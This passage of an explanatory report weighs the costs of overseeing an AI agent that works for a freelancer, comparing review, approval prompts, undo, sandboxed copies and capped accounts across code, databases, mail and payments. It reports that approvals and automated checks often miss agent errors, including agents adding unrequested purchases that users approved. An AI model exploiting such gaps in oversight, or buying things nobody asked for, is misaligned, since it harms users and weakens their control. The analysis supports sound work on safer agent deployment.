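At $60 an hour, the freelancer's time costs $1 a minute. If her quick review missed about 61% of errors, as Dissanayake and colleagues' participants did, the totals would rise to $3.82 and $5.47. A longer review might catch more, but five extra minutes would cost $5, more than the whole expected loss.

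The 20% is still plausible, because large errors are often the easiest to see. Suppose the $4.00 comes partly from mass deletions (one task in 2,000, at $6,000 each) and partly from small mistakes (one task in 100, at $100 each). If review misses 5% of the deletions and 60% of the small mistakes, the remaining loss is $0.15 plus $0.60, or $0.75, which is close to the $0.80 in the table. A program that stops any merge with more than 20 deletions would catch most of the expensive errors without taking her time.

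By the same arithmetic, approvals save almost nothing or cost more than direct access. At $60 an hour, the 142 seconds in Yan's study cost $2.37. If approval prevented 59.6% of the expected loss, the remaining $1.62 would bring the total to $3.98, about the same as direct access. If it prevented only 13.6%, as in Anthropic's experiment, the total would be $5.82. These comparisons are rough because neither study measured exactly the kind of error in the model.

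Undo does much better. If keeping a snapshot costs $0.10, undo only has to recover about 48% of the expected loss to match the copy at $2.20. It can be cheaper because the freelancer doesn't review the 499 tasks in 500 that go well. But someone has to notice the error, and mistakes that a review would miss may also go unnoticed until they are hard to undo. The copy is better when an error does harm before anyone notices, for instance if clients see a wrong price on her website.

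She can also copy less, which leaves less to review and fewer chances of a conflict. Respira's *How to Sandbox AI WordPress Edits (Without a Staging Site)* describes software that duplicates one web page, lets an agent edit the duplicate and replaces the live page after the owner approves. The company counts 2,210 such duplicates and 680 rollbacks. It doesn't say how many rollbacks followed an agent's mistake, but judging by the total, owners still seem to need a way to undo changes they have approved.

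If a $2,000 loss would leave the freelancer unable to pay her rent, she might reasonably choose a copy that costs slightly more on average than direct access, much as people buy insurance.

### Code

Code is the best fit for a full working copy because developers already have tools for comparing and merging versions, and automated tests do part of the review. In auto mode, Anthropic lets Claude Code edit files inside a project without any check, because developers can review those edits through version control. At Adobe and the robotics company Nuro, agents work in auto mode and engineers receive finished pull requests.

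A copy also removes most interruptions. From the logs of 52 real coding sessions, Zhao calculated that asking before every change would interrupt 53% of tool calls, and that pre-approving a list of commands would lower this to 29%. With Aegis OS, which asks mainly when the agent applies its work to the original project, the figure was 1.1%. These figures don't measure the quality of the one remaining review.

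An agent working in a copy of the code loses little usefulness as long as it can run the program and its tests there. The exception is work on live servers, which the copy doesn't include. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

### Database records

A development database works well for building an application. Supabase advises customers to connect agents to a development project with invented or disguised data, not to production. In *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers*, Supabase acknowledges that people who build software mainly by prompting an AI often don't create separate environments.

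Replit's separation of the development and live databases makes it harder to correct live records. In *Go back to unified Database*, a user posting as ericgurr wanted an agent to fix inaccurate data but found that it could modify only the development copy. The user decided to make the corrections by hand in the database console, which protects the records from the agent but still leaves room for typing mistakes.

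For a large correction, a branch of the real database with a row-by-row merge would suit the freelancer better than a development database full of test records. She would spend some time resolving merge conflicts but keep the agent's work. For one wrong address, a prompt showing the old and new values is enough. Supabase's read-only mode also disables creating and merging branches, so the agent can't read production in that mode and try out repairs in a branch through the same connection.

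### Mailboxes

A working copy would suit a reorganisation of 12,000 messages, since moving and deleting old mail has no effect outside the mailbox. But the documented products work in the live mailbox. Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* explains that Claude asks by default before it sends, replies to or forwards a message. In auto mode, an automated check can allow these actions without asking, and Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky ones. The freelancer would have to export her mail to get a copy and find software to merge the changes, which would cost far more than $0.10.

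Labels and drafts can provide much of the same protection as a copy. The agent can label old newsletters "Delete?" and draft the three replies, leaving her to delete the newsletters and send the replies herself. Google's tools already allow this. She loses some convenience, because unwanted messages stay until she deletes them and no reply goes out while she is away. The agent can still read all her mail, so a reduced copy would be safer for confidential letters.

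The freelancer could also give the agent its own account. Microsoft's *Agent 365 Identity* describes agents with their own mailbox and file storage. These agents need a paid licence, and they need explicit permission to reach anything else. She could forward only the messages a task requires, and colleagues would see that the agent had written the replies. But this wouldn't help if she wanted her own mailbox tidied. Microsoft also lets agents act on a user's behalf with that user's permissions, which is useful for reading her mail but removes most of the separation.

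### Payments

A cloned payment service is enough for rehearsals. When a freelancer has a real invoice to pay, the agent can prepare the payment in a working copy, and her software can hold it until she approves it. She loses little by this if she pays only a few invoices a month, though a payment may be late if she doesn't see the request.

A single approval request spares the freelancer the fatigue of a long session, but she can still approve the wrong thing. In Yan's study, about a third of the participants who had to approve every action allowed a $25 airport lounge pass or $12 travel insurance that they had not asked for. They weren't spending their own money, so they may have been less careful than usual. The freelancer's software should show the invoice next to the payment and warn her if the account number differs from the supplier's last one.

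For small, frequent payments, she could give the agent a separate account with $200 in it. If every costly error in the model were a wrong payment, this would reduce the largest loss from $2,000 to $200 and the expected cost from $4.00 to $0.40 a task, without any review. She would still need to approve payments too large for that account, such as a $900 invoice.
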